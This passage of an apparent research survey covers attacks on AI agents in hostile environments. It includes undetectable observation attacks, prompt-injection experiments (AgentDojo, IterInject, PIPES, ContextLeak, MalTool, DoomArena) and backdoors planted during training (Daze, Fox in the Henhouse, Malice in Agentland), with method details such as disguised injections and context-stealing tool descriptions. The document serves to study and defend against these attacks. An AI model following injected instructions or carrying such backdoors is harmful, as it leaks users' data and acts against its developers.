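With a divergence of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 3%, no detector can catch more than about 17% of attacks. But divergence adds up over independent runs. After 50 runs it reaches 5, and the inequality no longer rules out a detector that catches more than 99% of attacks. More runs don't help detect a perfect attack, because its divergence is zero in every run.

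A one-step example in the paper shows what the attacker gives up to be undetectable. The environment is in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and picks one of two actions. One action is right in A and the other is right in B. Without an attack, the victim's expected return is 1.

An ordinary attacker always shows the wrong state, so the victim always picks the wrong action and its return is 0. But the victim now sees A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, and could notice this over many rounds. The undetectable attacker shows B whenever the state is A, and shows A half the time when the state is B. The victim then sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, the same as without an attack. The victim's return is 1/6.

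That figure depends on the two states having different rewards. If a wrong action earns nothing, the reported returns imply a reward of 2 for the right action in A and 1/2 in B. The honest return is then 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. Under the undetectable attack, the victim is right only in half of the B cases, so its return is 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6. If both rewards were 1, its return under the attack would be 1/3. The attacker does better with the unequal rewards because it can lie every time in the state where a mistake loses the most reward.

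A victim that ignored its observation and always took the action suited to A would earn 2/3, four times as much as one that trusts what it sees. But it could not infer from its observations that it should do this, so it would need a general policy about how far to trust their source.

The experiments use four standard simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a simple robot run. To build perfect attacks, Franzmeyer and colleagues chose a false starting state and computed every later observation from the environment's actual rules and the victim's actions. In the balancing task, the victim saw a consistent world that responded correctly to its actions, while the real pole fell over.

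The researchers trained the ε-illusory attacks by reinforcement learning and tested them against a detector that had learned from runs without an attack, with its false-alarm rate set to 3%. The detector caught nearly all of the older attacks, which limit the size of each change to an observation but not its detectability, and it rarely caught the illusory ones. The older attacks did more damage when there was no detector, but the illusory attacks did the most once the researchers counted a detected attack as a failure. The researchers had matched ε to the detector's sensitivity in each task, so the result applies to an attacker who knows the detector, and a better detector might still catch the illusory attacks.

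Ten people who didn't know about such attacks also watched videos of two of the tasks and judged whether each showed the same system as an honest introductory video. They reliably flagged the older attacks but flagged illusory attacks about as often as honest runs, and the difference was not statistically significant. A study with ten participants and short videos is weak evidence about human overseers in general.

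### What gives the attacker away

How well the covert attacker stays hidden depends on how accurate their model is. Suppose they believe the tank loses 12% of its water per step when it really loses 10%. Their simulated drift levels off at 1/0.12 ≈ 8.3 cm while the true drift is 10 cm, so the gauge shows about 51.7 cm if the controller keeps adding 5 cm. Smith argues that such errors stay hidden as long as they are smaller than those the controller's designers allowed for, since every controller has to tolerate some mismatch with the real plant. He left a precise bound to future work.

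An independent channel can also expose the attack. A second gauge that the attacker can't alter would show 60 cm, but an extra gauge helps only if it measures something the attack affects. Taheri and colleagues prove that in linear systems, an attacker who wants to inject arbitrary commands through certain inputs must control every sensor those inputs influence. In their model of a fighter aircraft, one control input affects only one of the three sensors, so an attacker using that input needs to falsify only that sensor. Each of the other three inputs affects all three sensors.

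An attacker can sometimes still hide from secure sensors by injecting a signal whose effects cancel at those sensors, although this restricts the attacker to signals with that property. Taheri and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation of the aircraft in which neither of the two secure sensors shows the attack.

A defender can also add a secret random variation, often called a watermark, to the commands. This exposes a replay, because the recording doesn't contain the variation, but it doesn't expose Smith's attacker, whose false gauge responds to the variation as the true one would.

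To protect against a covert attack, a secret has to make the attacker's model of the system wrong. Suppose the controller doubles each command before sending it and the tank's valve halves what it receives. A 5 cm command is sent as 10 and halved back to 5, but the attacker's extra 1 cm, added in transit, is halved to 0.5. The true level therefore drifts by only 5 cm, while the attacker still subtracts 10 from the gauge reading. If the controller's orders don't change, the reading falls to 45 cm, which makes the attack visible. The protection lasts only until the attacker learns the factor and can correct for it. Taheri and colleagues describe earlier schemes of this general type, which use modulation and watermarking to deprive the attacker of knowledge about the system.

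Their own scheme is designed to work even if the attacker knows the code. An encoder beside the controller mixes the commands together, and a decoder beside the plant separates them again, so the controller's commands arrive unchanged. Anything the attacker injects between the two passes only through the decoder, which spreads it across several inputs, so it affects sensors it wouldn't otherwise have reached. The attacker can't cancel these effects if one input and two sensors are beyond their reach and certain algebraic conditions hold. The proof leaves out noise, though the simulation includes it.

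### What a proof about prompt injection covers

These results concern whether a victim can notice an attack. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, instead asks whether planted instructions let an attacker learn secrets the agent would otherwise have kept. In the agents he considers, a trusted planner fixes the list of tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted. The language model carries out steps such as summarising an email, and a monitor outside the model allows or refuses each call.

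The classical standard, noninterference, requires that nothing the attacker sees depend on the user's secrets. That is too strict for an assistant whose job is to answer meeting requests with the user's free times. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content.

In this framework, a leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker supplies the same content, but the user's secrets differ and the attacker sees different results. An agent is relatively secure if, for each of its leaks, the reference agent also has a leak between the same two secrets, possibly in response to different content from the attacker. If an email tricks the assistant into sending the user's calendar, the assistant is still relatively secure, because the reference agent would send the calendar in response to an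 ordinary meeting request. If the email also obtains a password reset code, the assistant is not relatively secure, because no email makes the reference agent send that code.

Every verdict holds for a stated attacker, whom Dongol describes along three axes:

- Observation: the attacker may see only the contents and order of the messages that reach them, or also their timing, or also which requests the monitor refuses.
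- Control of the model: the attacker decides which texts the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them.
- Injection: an obeyed instruction may cause a single tool call, run a whole program, or corrupt the answer of a separate model that has no tools.

The results assume that the attacker chooses the model's behaviour, so they do not depend on how well any real model resists. Under this assumption, some popular defences fail by definition. For example, marking untrusted text so that the model knows not to obey it gives no protection against a model that obeys marked text.

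The main result is the fence theorem, which concerns a monitor (the "fence") that withdraws certain tools the first time the agent reads untrusted content. If injected instructions can call only those tools, and the monitor never restores them, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The theorem assumes that each injection is a single call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees only the contents and order of messages. The proof works because the monitor silently refuses every injected call, so the attacker sees what the reference agent would have shown them.

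Timing can defeat restrictions on an agent's tool calls. If the agent reads an untrusted email and withdraws its sending tool one step later, an injected call can go out in between. If the monitor allows one message per run, an injected message can use up the allowance before the legitimate one is sent. Asking the user to approve "the next message" fails for the same reason. Approving the exact text works unless the attacker can see when messages are sent. In that case, the attacker may learn whether a secret matches the approved text, because a match lets the injected copy go out early.

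Dongol reaches verdicts on 25 small example agents and verifies the theory in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof, so the remaining doubt is whether the definitions capture what matters. Relative security covers which secrets an attacker can tell apart, but not how quickly. Suppose the reference agent only answers whether one guess at a secret is right, while the injected agent sends the whole secret. The injected agent still passes, because for any two secrets, some guess would tell them apart. A stricter version of the definition rules this out, and the fence theorem holds under that version too. A monitor that refuses every call also passes, so a developer has to check separately that the agent still does its job.

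### Which assumptions hold for language-model agents

Smith's tank is linear and a shop isn't, but this turns out not to protect the agent. Linearity matters to Smith because his attacker can only add to messages. The hostile supplier can replace them. In the earlier notation for agents, the supplier keeps a fictional state fₜ beside the real one and updates it by the honest rules:

fₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | fₜ, aₜ) and oₜ₊₁ ~ Ω(· | fₜ₊₁).

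In practice, the supplier runs the ordinary shop software on a second database while the warehouse ships used pumps. If the first page is also what an honest shop would show, every later page appears with exactly the same probability as in the honest shop, whatever the agent clicks. The divergence is zero, so no agent, however intelligent, can find a difference in the pages. This construction adds control of the actions' effects to the one Franzmeyer and colleagues used for their perfect attacks. A malicious simulator could also use it.

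Other attackers have a harder time because they don't own the honest software. Much as Smith's attacker subtracts their own contribution, the page-reading tool subtracted $60 from both prices, displaying the $219 pump as $159 and the $231 total as $171. If the agent enters a code for 10% off the pump, the true total falls to $209.10. A tool that keeps subtracting $60 displays $149.10, but a $159 pump with that discount and $12 delivery costs $155.10, so an agent that checks the arithmetic can catch the error. Such an attacker must predict more of the environment when the agent has more ways to act.

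The assumption least likely to hold in an open environment is that the victim has no independent channel. The theorem about sensors still gives a useful rule of thumb: a check helps only if the fraud would change its result. For example, a card statement can't reveal that a $176 pump sold as new was used, because the charge is correct either way.

The detection theory also assumes that the victim knows what honest operation looks like, since Franzmeyer and colleagues let the victim sample the unattacked environment beforehand. An agent visiting an unfamiliar shop has no such baseline, so the attacker only has to resemble some honest shop, which is easier than matching the statistics of one particular system. However, a language model already knows roughly what pumps cost, independently of the supplier.

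Secret codes, like signatures, require an honest party at the other end, so they can protect against attacks by a relay or a page-reading tool but not by a hostile supplier.

Dongol's guarantee transfers least well because of what it excludes. He assumes the attacker can't answer tool calls, because an attacker running a search engine could read the user's data in the query and then choose the reply. He also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, and attacks that cause harm without revealing a secret. The pump purchase falls outside the theorem for all three reasons. The shop's pages respond to the agent's searches, the model decides each click after reading the last page, and shipping a used pump reveals no secret. A fence would also stop the purchase if it withdrew the payment tool when the agent opened the shop's first page.

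The theorem fits narrower tasks better, such as summarising a supplier's manual for the user, where the plan is known in advance and needs no outgoing calls after the agent has read the manual. Even then, the program that runs the plan and the monitor that enforces the fence must be trustworthy, and an attacker who runs the harness controls both.

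## Experiments on running agents in hostile environments

Dongol's proof allows for a model that obeys any instruction an attacker plants. Real models ignore many such instructions, and a developer can't learn how many from a proof. Experiments estimate the attack success rate, which is how often an agent does what the attacker wanted, by running the agent on ordinary tasks and tampering with something it reads or uses. They differ mainly in the advantage they give the attacker, such as knowledge of the task, feedback from the agent or control of a tool.

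### Knowledge of the task and the model

An attacker who plants text in an email may know exactly what the user will ask the agent to do, or only that the agent handles email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* measures how much this knowledge matters. It uses AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. The researchers paired five user tasks with four attacker goals in each setting, for 80 pairs in total. In one pair, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event, and the attacker wants the agent to email a stranger. A program checks the accounts after each run, so the attack counts as a failure if the agent only claims to have sent the email.

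The attacker was a language model, GPT-5. It wrote several injections, tested each on the target, kept the best and wrote variations on them. In one condition, the researchers gave it the exact task and the contents of the accounts. In the other, it had to find wording that would work for unknown tasks, using 18 pairs from the office, banking and Slack settings as practice. The researchers ran each search four times and tried each result six times, for a total of 1,920 runs per condition and target.

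Knowing the exact task made almost no difference to the attacker's average success rate. Tailored injections succeeded in 44.6% of runs against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and general ones in 45.2%. Against GPT-5, the rates were 4.5% and 4.7%. However, the general injections worked at least once on 30% of the pairs against GPT-5, compared with about 14% for the tailored ones. They never worked against GPT-5 in the travel setting, where the attacker hadn't practised. An attacker therefore seems to need to know what kind of work the agent does, but not the particular request. Both conditions also gave the attacker the agent's tool definitions and prompt format, so the study doesn't cover an attacker who knows nothing.

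The researchers also tried an attacker who has the model's weights and can calculate which small changes to a string of characters make the model more likely to comply. This attack did about half as well on Qwen3-4B, at 23.0% and 24.1%. Choosing the changes at random worked at least as well as calculating them, so the method may be a poor way to use the weights.

The strings mostly failed on models from other companies. Strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method requires access to a model's weights, which these companies keep private, so an attacker can use it against their models only when strings found on an open model also work on them.

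The attack's success depends heavily on which model the attacker uses. When GPT-5-mini wrote the general injections instead of GPT-5, their success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7% against Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% against GPT-5. Attackers and developers both have stronger models now, so these rates will soon be out of date. The attacker model's safety training also sometimes interfered with the attack, because some of the injections it wrote included warnings not to trust them.

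### Feedback from the agent

Chen and colleagues tested what an attacker gains by watching the agent and revising the attack. Their system, IterInject, starts from a stock of disguises, such as text written to look like an error-recovery step. They compared it with AgentVigil, an earlier automated attack that makes more generic changes, and with the fixed attack texts that come with two benchmarks, AgentDojo (510 cases) and InjecAgent (248 cases). The table gives attack success rates in percent.

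| Model | AgentDojo: fixed text | AgentDojo: AgentVigil | AgentDojo: IterInject | InjecAgent: fixed text | InjecAgent: AgentVigil | InjecAgent: IterInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6 | 18.2 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 33.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1 | 23.1 | 26.5 | 2.0 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9 | 39.2 | 47.8 | 3.2 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3 | 29.0 | 32.4 | 3.6 | 53.6 | 64.5 |

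Both automated attacks succeeded more often than the fixed texts on every model, though IterInject's lead over AgentVigil is inconsistent. The gap between the automated attacks and the fixed texts is largest on InjecAgent. A developer who tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with InjecAgent's own texts would have measured a 3% attack success rate and might have thought the agent safe, even though an attacker who keeps revising the text succeeds about 90% of the time.

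An attacker who revises also gets more attempts, so the comparison with fixed texts doesn't isolate the value of feedback. A breakdown of results on Qwen3.5-27B partly isolates it. In the InjecAgent cases where the agent has to find private information and send it out, the plain text succeeded 6% of the time, a disguise raised this to 19%, and a disguise with revisions raised it to 34%. When the model that rewrote the text could also see every earlier version and its result, the rate reached 60%. Extra attempts explain little of that last increase, since the average number of revisions per target only rose from 2.45 to 2.69. For harmful actions that don't involve stealing data, seeing the history only raised the rate from 67% to 69%.

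An agent often completes the user's task even when an attack succeeds. On AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash achieved both the attacker's goal and the user's in 28.8% of cases, or about three-fifths of the successful attacks. A user in those cases would have had no failed task to make them suspicious.

Chen and colleagues also tried nine attacker goals on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. The plain instruction fully achieved one goal and IterInject achieved five: all three that involved leaking information, two of the three that involved running something once, and none of the three that involved making lasting changes to files. However, the harness was running MiniMax-M2.1, a model from another company, and approved every permission request automatically, so these results don't show how Claude Code would perform with a Claude model and a user who reads the requests.

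To find out why some injections work, the researchers examined Qwen3.5-27B's internal computations on 90 AgentDojo cases. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and in each one it gives some parts of the text more weight, or attention, than others. Successful injections drew more attention than failed ones in layers 31 to 47. Blocking attention to the planted text in those layers changed the agent's behaviour in 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 for earlier layers and 3 for later ones. Attention in those layers evidently matters, but it is at best part of the explanation, because most of the attacks still worked when it was blocked.

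### A false claim in one field

An attacker can also mislead an agent about the facts. In an example from *PIPES*, a user asks for mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. Honest Bowl is rated 4.5 and Attacker Noodles is rated 3.9. Restaurants write their own descriptive tags, and Attacker Noodles uses one to claim that the platform rates it 4.9. The agent relies on the tag and orders there. The order would match the user's request if the tag were true, so a filter that looks for actions at odds with the request has no basis for flagging it.

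The researchers built 135 cases on VitaBench, which simulates food delivery, in-store services and travel booking, and took 60 more from AgentDyn, which covers shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. The attacker had up to ten attempts at each case, and after each failure it saw the target's response, tool calls and reasoning.

Averaged over the six groups of tasks, the attack succeeded in 84.7% of cases against Gemma 4 31B, an open model, and 21.6% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's rates were 33% to 39% on the three VitaBench groups but only 0% to 10% on AgentDyn. The researchers built the VitaBench cases from Gemma's runs and had Luna take over from a replay of Gemma's earlier steps. Luna might have approached the task differently if it had started from the beginning.

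*PIPES* counts a case as a success if any of ten attempts works, while the 4.5% for GPT-5 in the study of attacker knowledge is an average over single runs. The 21.6% in *PIPES* is therefore not evidence of a worse result. If each attempt had an independent 2.4% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed in 21.6% of cases.

The reported rates also combine injected text that states a false fact with text that gives an order, so they don't show which works better. They show that one injected field can be enough for an attack to succeed, even when the rest of the response is accurate. In the noodle example, the agent could have noticed the conflict because the listing still contains the true rating of 3.9, but a hostile platform would have changed the rating itself.

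### Control of a tool

A harness gives the model a description of each tool so that it knows when to call the tool and what to send it. The agent therefore has good reason to follow these descriptions, even when an outsider wrote them. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that present a tool as necessary for the agent's work and private context as an input the tool needs to function correctly. This context was the user's prompt, the conversation so far or the list of installed tools. The descriptions contain no command to steal anything, and the agent sends the private context as an ordinary input when it calls the tool.

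The researchers trained a small model to write these descriptions by trying them on simulated users. A description earned nothing if the agent didn't select the tool. If it did, the reward was 1 plus a score for how completely the agent had passed on the context. They then measured copying accuracy with an edit score:

score = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text).

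If an agent copies a 50-word prompt and gets five words wrong, the score is about 0.9.

In tests of ContextLeak on 200 new simulated users, an agent running Qwen-3-8B selected the hostile tool in 92% of cases when the target was the user's prompt, 89% when it was the conversation and 86% when it was the tool list. When the agent selected the tool, it copied the prompt almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.99. For ToolHijacker, an earlier attack that aims only to get a tool selected, the figures on the same prompts were 85% and 0.74. The tool list was harder to extract in full. ContextLeak obtained about 65% of the tool names on average, and ToolHijacker 29%.

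The same descriptions worked on models that the attack had not trained against. GPT-5.1 selected the tool in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the context type. In a separate test, the researchers gave Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 different descriptions, developed against Qwen3.5-9B, for hostile memory tools. It selected the hostile tool in 22 of 100 cases. That test offered 20 tools, and adding tools had reduced success in the main experiments, so the lower rate may be due to the longer list or the different descriptions as much as to the model.

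Jia and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow tool descriptions more faithfully. The evidence is mixed. GPT-5.1 was more vulnerable than GPT-4.1, but in attacks that targeted the user's prompt, the small Qwen-3.5-9B was more vulnerable than either. In AgentDojo, GPT-5 was far harder to attack than Qwen3-4B. These findings are compatible if better models have learned to reject text meant to override the user, but not tool requests for more than the tool needs.

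The attack requires the user to have already installed the tool. The tool in the experiment did nothing with what it received, so the experiment shows only what an agent would hand over. *MalTool* examines what a hostile tool could do next, through the code behind its description. Once the agent calls a tool on the user's computer, that code runs with the agent's access to files, and the model's good judgement no longer protects the user.

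Researchers asked coding models to write tools with 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including sending files to an outside server, deleting the agent's memory, encrypting files and using up processor time. A checking program ran each tool in a closed environment and accepted it only if it did the intended harm and wasn't too similar to earlier ones. Otherwise, the program requested another. This produced 100 working tools for each behaviour. Without the checker, success rates ranged from 2% to 100%, depending on the model and the behaviour. Safety training didn't prevent any of the behaviours. With four commercial models, a working tool cost one to three cents on average.

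The team also inserted the harmful functions into 5,727 real tools from public directories. They ran 130 of these by hand, and all of them still worked as advertised while causing the harm.

Scanners caught few of the harmful tools without also flagging many harmless ones. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, missed all 1,300 of the standalone tools. A rule that rejected anything flagged by at least one of six scanners would still have missed about a quarter of them, including 85 of the 100 that hijacked a graphics processor. It would also have rejected about two-thirds of the repositories of real tools that the researchers set aside as harmless.

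*MalTool* doesn't report an attack success rate against running agents. The harmful code almost always works once called, so in practice the rate would be roughly the chance that a user installs the tool multiplied by the chance that the agent then calls it. *ContextLeak* gives some idea of how likely an agent is to call an installed tool, but neither study measures how likely a user is to install it.

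### Choosing which component is hostile

Most of these experiments fix one attack surface in advance. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets the tester choose it. The tester specifies the hostile component, the attack and the event that counts as a successful attack, such as the agent issuing a refund. A wrapper around an existing test environment runs each of the agent's actions as usual, then adds the attacker's content to the result before the agent receives it. The tester can move the same attack from a shop to a discussion forum without rewriting it.

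The DoomArena figures are attack success rates in percent, measured without defences. The models tested date from 2024, so the figures are useful for comparing components but not for judging current agents.

| Hostile component | Tasks | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who wants unauthorised compensation | 50 airline tasks | 29.3 | 2.7 |
| Product catalogue that asks for customers' details | 115 retail tasks | 34.8 | 39.1 |
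| Customer and catalogue together | Retail tasks | 70.8 | 39.5 |
| Banner advertisement | 114 forum tasks | 80.7 | 60.5 |
| Pop-up advertisement | 114 forum tasks | 97.4 | 88.5 |
| Banner and pop-up together | 114 forum tasks | 98.2 | 96.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better than GPT-4o at resisting a dishonest customer, but slightly worse at resisting a dishonest catalogue. A developer who had tested the models only against the dishonest customer would have chosen the slightly weaker one for an agent that reads other companies' catalogues.

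It is unclear how much of the increase from 2.7% to 39.1% is due to the hostile component. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the increase to the change in threat model, but the tasks also changed from airline to retail, as did the attacker's goal and the way the agent worked. The 70.8% figure also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers counted only trials in which both attacks had a chance to run.

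Some of the most successful attacks were also the easiest to notice. Under the pop-up attack, neither model completed any of the user's forum tasks. The hostile catalogue attack succeeded less often, but in 15% to 18% of retail tasks the agent both gave away the customer's details and completed the task.

### Defenders who deceive intruding agents

Sometimes the defender controls the environment. When an intruder sends an agent to break into a company's network, the company controls the machines the agent explores and can feed it false information. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tested this in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* with Mantis, a system that sets up decoy services that look easy to break into. When an agent attacks a decoy, the decoy's replies contain planted instructions that either waste the agent's effort or lead it to compromise the intruder's own machine. They reported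 that this worked more than 95% of the time.

That figure comes from 2024 models, and current ones may be harder to fool. The decoys also rely on prompt injection, since they work by getting the agent to follow instructions. But the defender controls which services the agent finds, how they respond and when the trap appears, which someone who posts a review can't do. The operator of a dishonest test range would have the same control over what a developer's agent encounters.

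### How much of the environment stays honest

In nearly all of these experiments, most of the environment works as it should. AgentDojo's simulated bank transfers money to the account the agent names. The restaurant in *PIPES* would receive the order the agent placed. The harness passes on every tool call unchanged. MalTool's code does more than it should, but no agent in the study has to decide whether to trust the code's results. *PIPES* does not test compromised tools or coordinated changes to several fields, and explicitly leaves both for future work.

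The owner of a fully hostile website could always imitate the weaker attacker, but the measured rates are not necessarily a minimum for such a site, because the experiments gave attackers other advantages. The attacker in *PIPES* could read the agent's private reasoning, which a website's owner normally can't do, and the owner may not get ten attempts at the same purchase. A tool's developer has to persuade people to install it. The rates are best read as evidence that a particular weakness exists and that a particular advantage makes it worse, not as the odds that an agent will come to harm on a hostile site.

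None of these experiments has one operator tell a consistent lie throughout a long task, with every page, price and receipt in agreement. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested consistent false worlds, but on agents that balance poles and control simple robots. Zhan and colleagues gave language-model agents false passages mixed with genuine ones. A decoy network gives its owner closer to that level of control, but Mantis uses it to deliver instructions.

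A test with a hostile shop should give the agent a source that the shop doesn't control, such as the manufacturer's price list or reviews on another site, without telling it to look there. Without such a source, the agent would buy at the same rate from a hostile shop as from an honest one with identical pages, so the attack success rate would only measure how often the agent completes a purchase. With the source available, the tester could measure how often the agent consults it before paying, and what the agent does when the source and the shop disagree. Repeating the test with one false field, then a false page, then a wholly false shop, while keeping the task, the attacker's goal and the number of attempts the same, would show how much each increase in control helps the attacker.

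## Experiments on training agents in hostile environments

A developer who trains an agent in someone else's environment uses what happens there to update the model's weights, so the environment helps shape the policy π. A hostile environment may therefore leave a backdoor in the model that persists after training ends. The attacker can then activate the backdoor by showing the agent a trigger, which may be as short as one line on a web page. By contrast, a dishonest shop that deceives an already trained agent leaves its weights unchanged, so the agent can usually buy from an honest shop the next day without trouble.

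The attacker's task depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate recorded runs, called traces, including any harmful actions in them. In reinforcement learning, the attacker has to make the harmful action earn reward.

### A simulator that plants a backdoor without seeing the reward

Earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning changed the agent's rewards. An attacker who writes the simulator often can't do that, because programs such as MuJoCo and PyBullet, which simulate the physics of robots, only receive an action and return the next state, and the developer's own code computes the reward. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called Daze that works without seeing or changing the rewards and without knowing what task the agent is learning.

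A simulator with Daze works as follows:

1. Most of the time, it behaves honestly. In a small share of states, it adds a trigger to what the agent sees, such as a checkerboard pattern in the corner of a game's screen.
2. If the agent responds with the attacker's target action, the simulator doesn't execute it. It shows the agent the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again as normal.
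3. If the agent does anything else, the simulator executes a random action instead. It continues to do so for several steps, whatever the agent chooses, and marks these steps with another small change to the observation.
4. The agent then regains control.

The simulated physics stays accurate throughout. The attack mainly targets the action channel, so the simulator may not execute the action the agent chose.

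An agent loses nothing by complying with the trigger, but if it ignores the trigger, it acts at random for some time, which earns less reward in most tasks. In the theoretical version of Daze, an agent that ignores the trigger takes one random step and then enters a random phase that continues with probability p after each step. This phase lasts 1/(1 − p) steps on average, so the agent takes an average of 1 + 1/(1 − p) random steps in total.

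Suppose p is 0.9, and the agent earns a reward of 1.0 per step when it is in control and 0.2 when it acts at random. Ignoring the trigger then leads to about 11 random steps, which reduce the agent's reward by 11 × 0.8 = 8.8. If the trigger appears after every 100 normal steps on average, an agent that always ignores it loses about 8% of its total reward, which pushes training towards the target action. These figures assume that the random steps don't leave the agent in a worse position, and the loss would be larger if, for example, a robot fell over during them.

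Rathbun and colleagues prove that every optimal policy in the altered simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears and is also optimal for the original task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy. This assumption could fail in some states, such as where two routes to a destination are equally long, but the researchers argue that Daze should still work if the agent has any chance of reaching other states where random actions do harm.

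Choosing the target action is harmless in the simulator because the simulator skips it, but a real robot executes it. If the target action is "accelerate", the robot has learned that choosing to accelerate when it sees the trigger has no bad consequences, so it drives into whatever is in front of it.

The researchers tested Daze on four Atari games, three MuJoCo control tasks and two robot tasks of their own. The trigger appeared in 0.3% of states in the Atari games and 1% in the MuJoCo tasks. Here, return means the agent's total reward when no trigger is present.

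| Task | Attack success rate (%) | Return with Daze | Return without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 99.3 | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 99.9 | 479.8 | 380.4 |
| Pacman | 99.4 | 591.8 | 628.7 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 465.6 | 476.5 |
| Half Cheetah (MuJoCo) | 92.4 | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper (MuJoCo) | 94.1 | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher (MuJoCo) | 98.5 | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection (wheeled robot) | 92.3 | 226.7 | 238.4 |
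| Waiter (robot carrying a ball) | 93.2 | 392.7 | 441.3 |

The poisoned agents performed about as well as the others on most tasks, though the waiter's return was 11% lower. Little of the training looked unusual because agents soon learned to comply; in Hopper, only 0.3% of steps fell in a random phase.

The MuJoCo experiments used a convenient trigger, an extra number that the researchers appended to the agent's input. The robot tasks were more realistic because the agents learned from simulated depth-camera images. The success rates for both come from simulation, but the researchers also loaded the trained robot policies onto real robots. With the trigger in view, the wheeled robot accelerated into a collision at the intersection, and the waiter robot turned sharply and dropped its ball. These runs show that such a backdoor can still work when a policy moves from simulation to hardware,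 but they do not show how often it would.

Rathbun and colleagues did not test Daze on language models, and there is good reason to doubt that it would transfer directly. An agent must sometimes try the target action before it can learn that the action avoids the random phase. An agent playing an Atari game has only a few actions and soon tries them all. In the continuous control tasks, the simulator guides the agent towards the target action by shortening the random phase when the agent's action is close to it. A language model would almost never write, by chance, a tool call that sends private data to a particular address. A hostile environment could prompt the model to make that call, but that would be a different attack and would leave text for the developer to find.

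### A training partner that loses on purpose

Developers also download ready-made agents for their own agents to practise against. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) shows that such an opponent can plant a backdoor using only legal moves.

The opponent usually plays to win. Occasionally it performs the trigger, which in most of the experiments is to do nothing for four steps. If the victim responds with the attacker's target actions, for example by also doing nothing for four steps, the opponent plays badly for a while and the victim scores. Daze instead penalizes the victim for not taking the target actions. In both attacks, the developer's reward code works correctly.

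The researchers set the chance of starting a trigger at 3% for their main comparison. Across three Atari games, two training algorithms and two types of neural network, the trigger worked between 31.4% and 91.3% of the time. The highest rate came from one combination in Boxing, and that victim's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when an opponent later spent 30% of its steps on triggers. Networks with a longer memory were more vulnerable in all six comparisons, probably because the benefit of obeying comes some time after the action.

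Liu and colleagues found training statistics with and without the attack hard to tell apart, but the attack can weaken the agent's normal play. In one version of Pong, the poisoned agent averaged 15.3 against an opponent that never used the trigger, compared with 18.9 for an agent trained without the attack. The opponent needs program code to track its own rewards and switch between playing well and playing badly, so a developer who accepted only plain neural networks as opponents would exclude this version of the attack.

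### How a hostile page enters a language model's training data

The evidence on language-model agents mostly concerns supervised fine-tuning. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, compare three threat models:

- Direct data poisoning: the attacker supplies traces in which a trigger is followed by a harmful action.
- A backdoored base model: the attacker supplies the model, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
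- Environment poisoning: the attacker controls a web page or tool that an agent visits while it collects training data, but has no access to the data set.

Environment poisoning exploits a common, cheap way to make training data. A developer has a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks, keeps the traces that look successful and fine-tunes a smaller "student" model on them. If a hostile page causes the teacher to do something harmful while completing a task, the trace still looks successful.

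In the customer-service experiment, the attacker ran a tool that appeared to keep a compliance log. The tool's replies contained an instruction to send the customer's personal details to an outside server. The teacher produced 4,000 traces, of which 200 (5%) contained the leak.

In the web experiment, the pages' code contained hidden instructions. Many copies of a teacher model explored the sites, a second model inferred a goal that each run might have served, and a third scored the run against that goal. Only high-scoring runs went into the training data. Despite this filtering, 1,242 of about 54,000 samples (2.3%) were poisoned.

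After fine-tuning, the customer-service student leaked data in 100% of tasks where the planted text appeared, and the web student did so in 91.7%. Task completion also rose, from 22.6% to 43.8% for the customer-service student and from 0.6% to 16.3% for the web student, so a developer who looked only at task success would have seen the new data as an improvement.

Because the trigger here is the planted instruction itself, Boisvert and colleagues tested whether the attack was just ordinary prompt injection by giving the same text to the students before fine-tuning. The untrained students leaked data in 17% and 41% of tasks, so training made the attack much more reliable. Part of the increase may come from training making the students more capable in general, especially on the web, where the untrained student could complete hardly any tasks and may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's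 instruction either.

The attacker needs only field-level control to do this, both while the teacher collects data and when the trained agent later encounters the same text. An attacker who owned the whole training environment could also choose the tasks and decide which runs count as successful. This experiment doesn't measure how much that would strengthen the attack.

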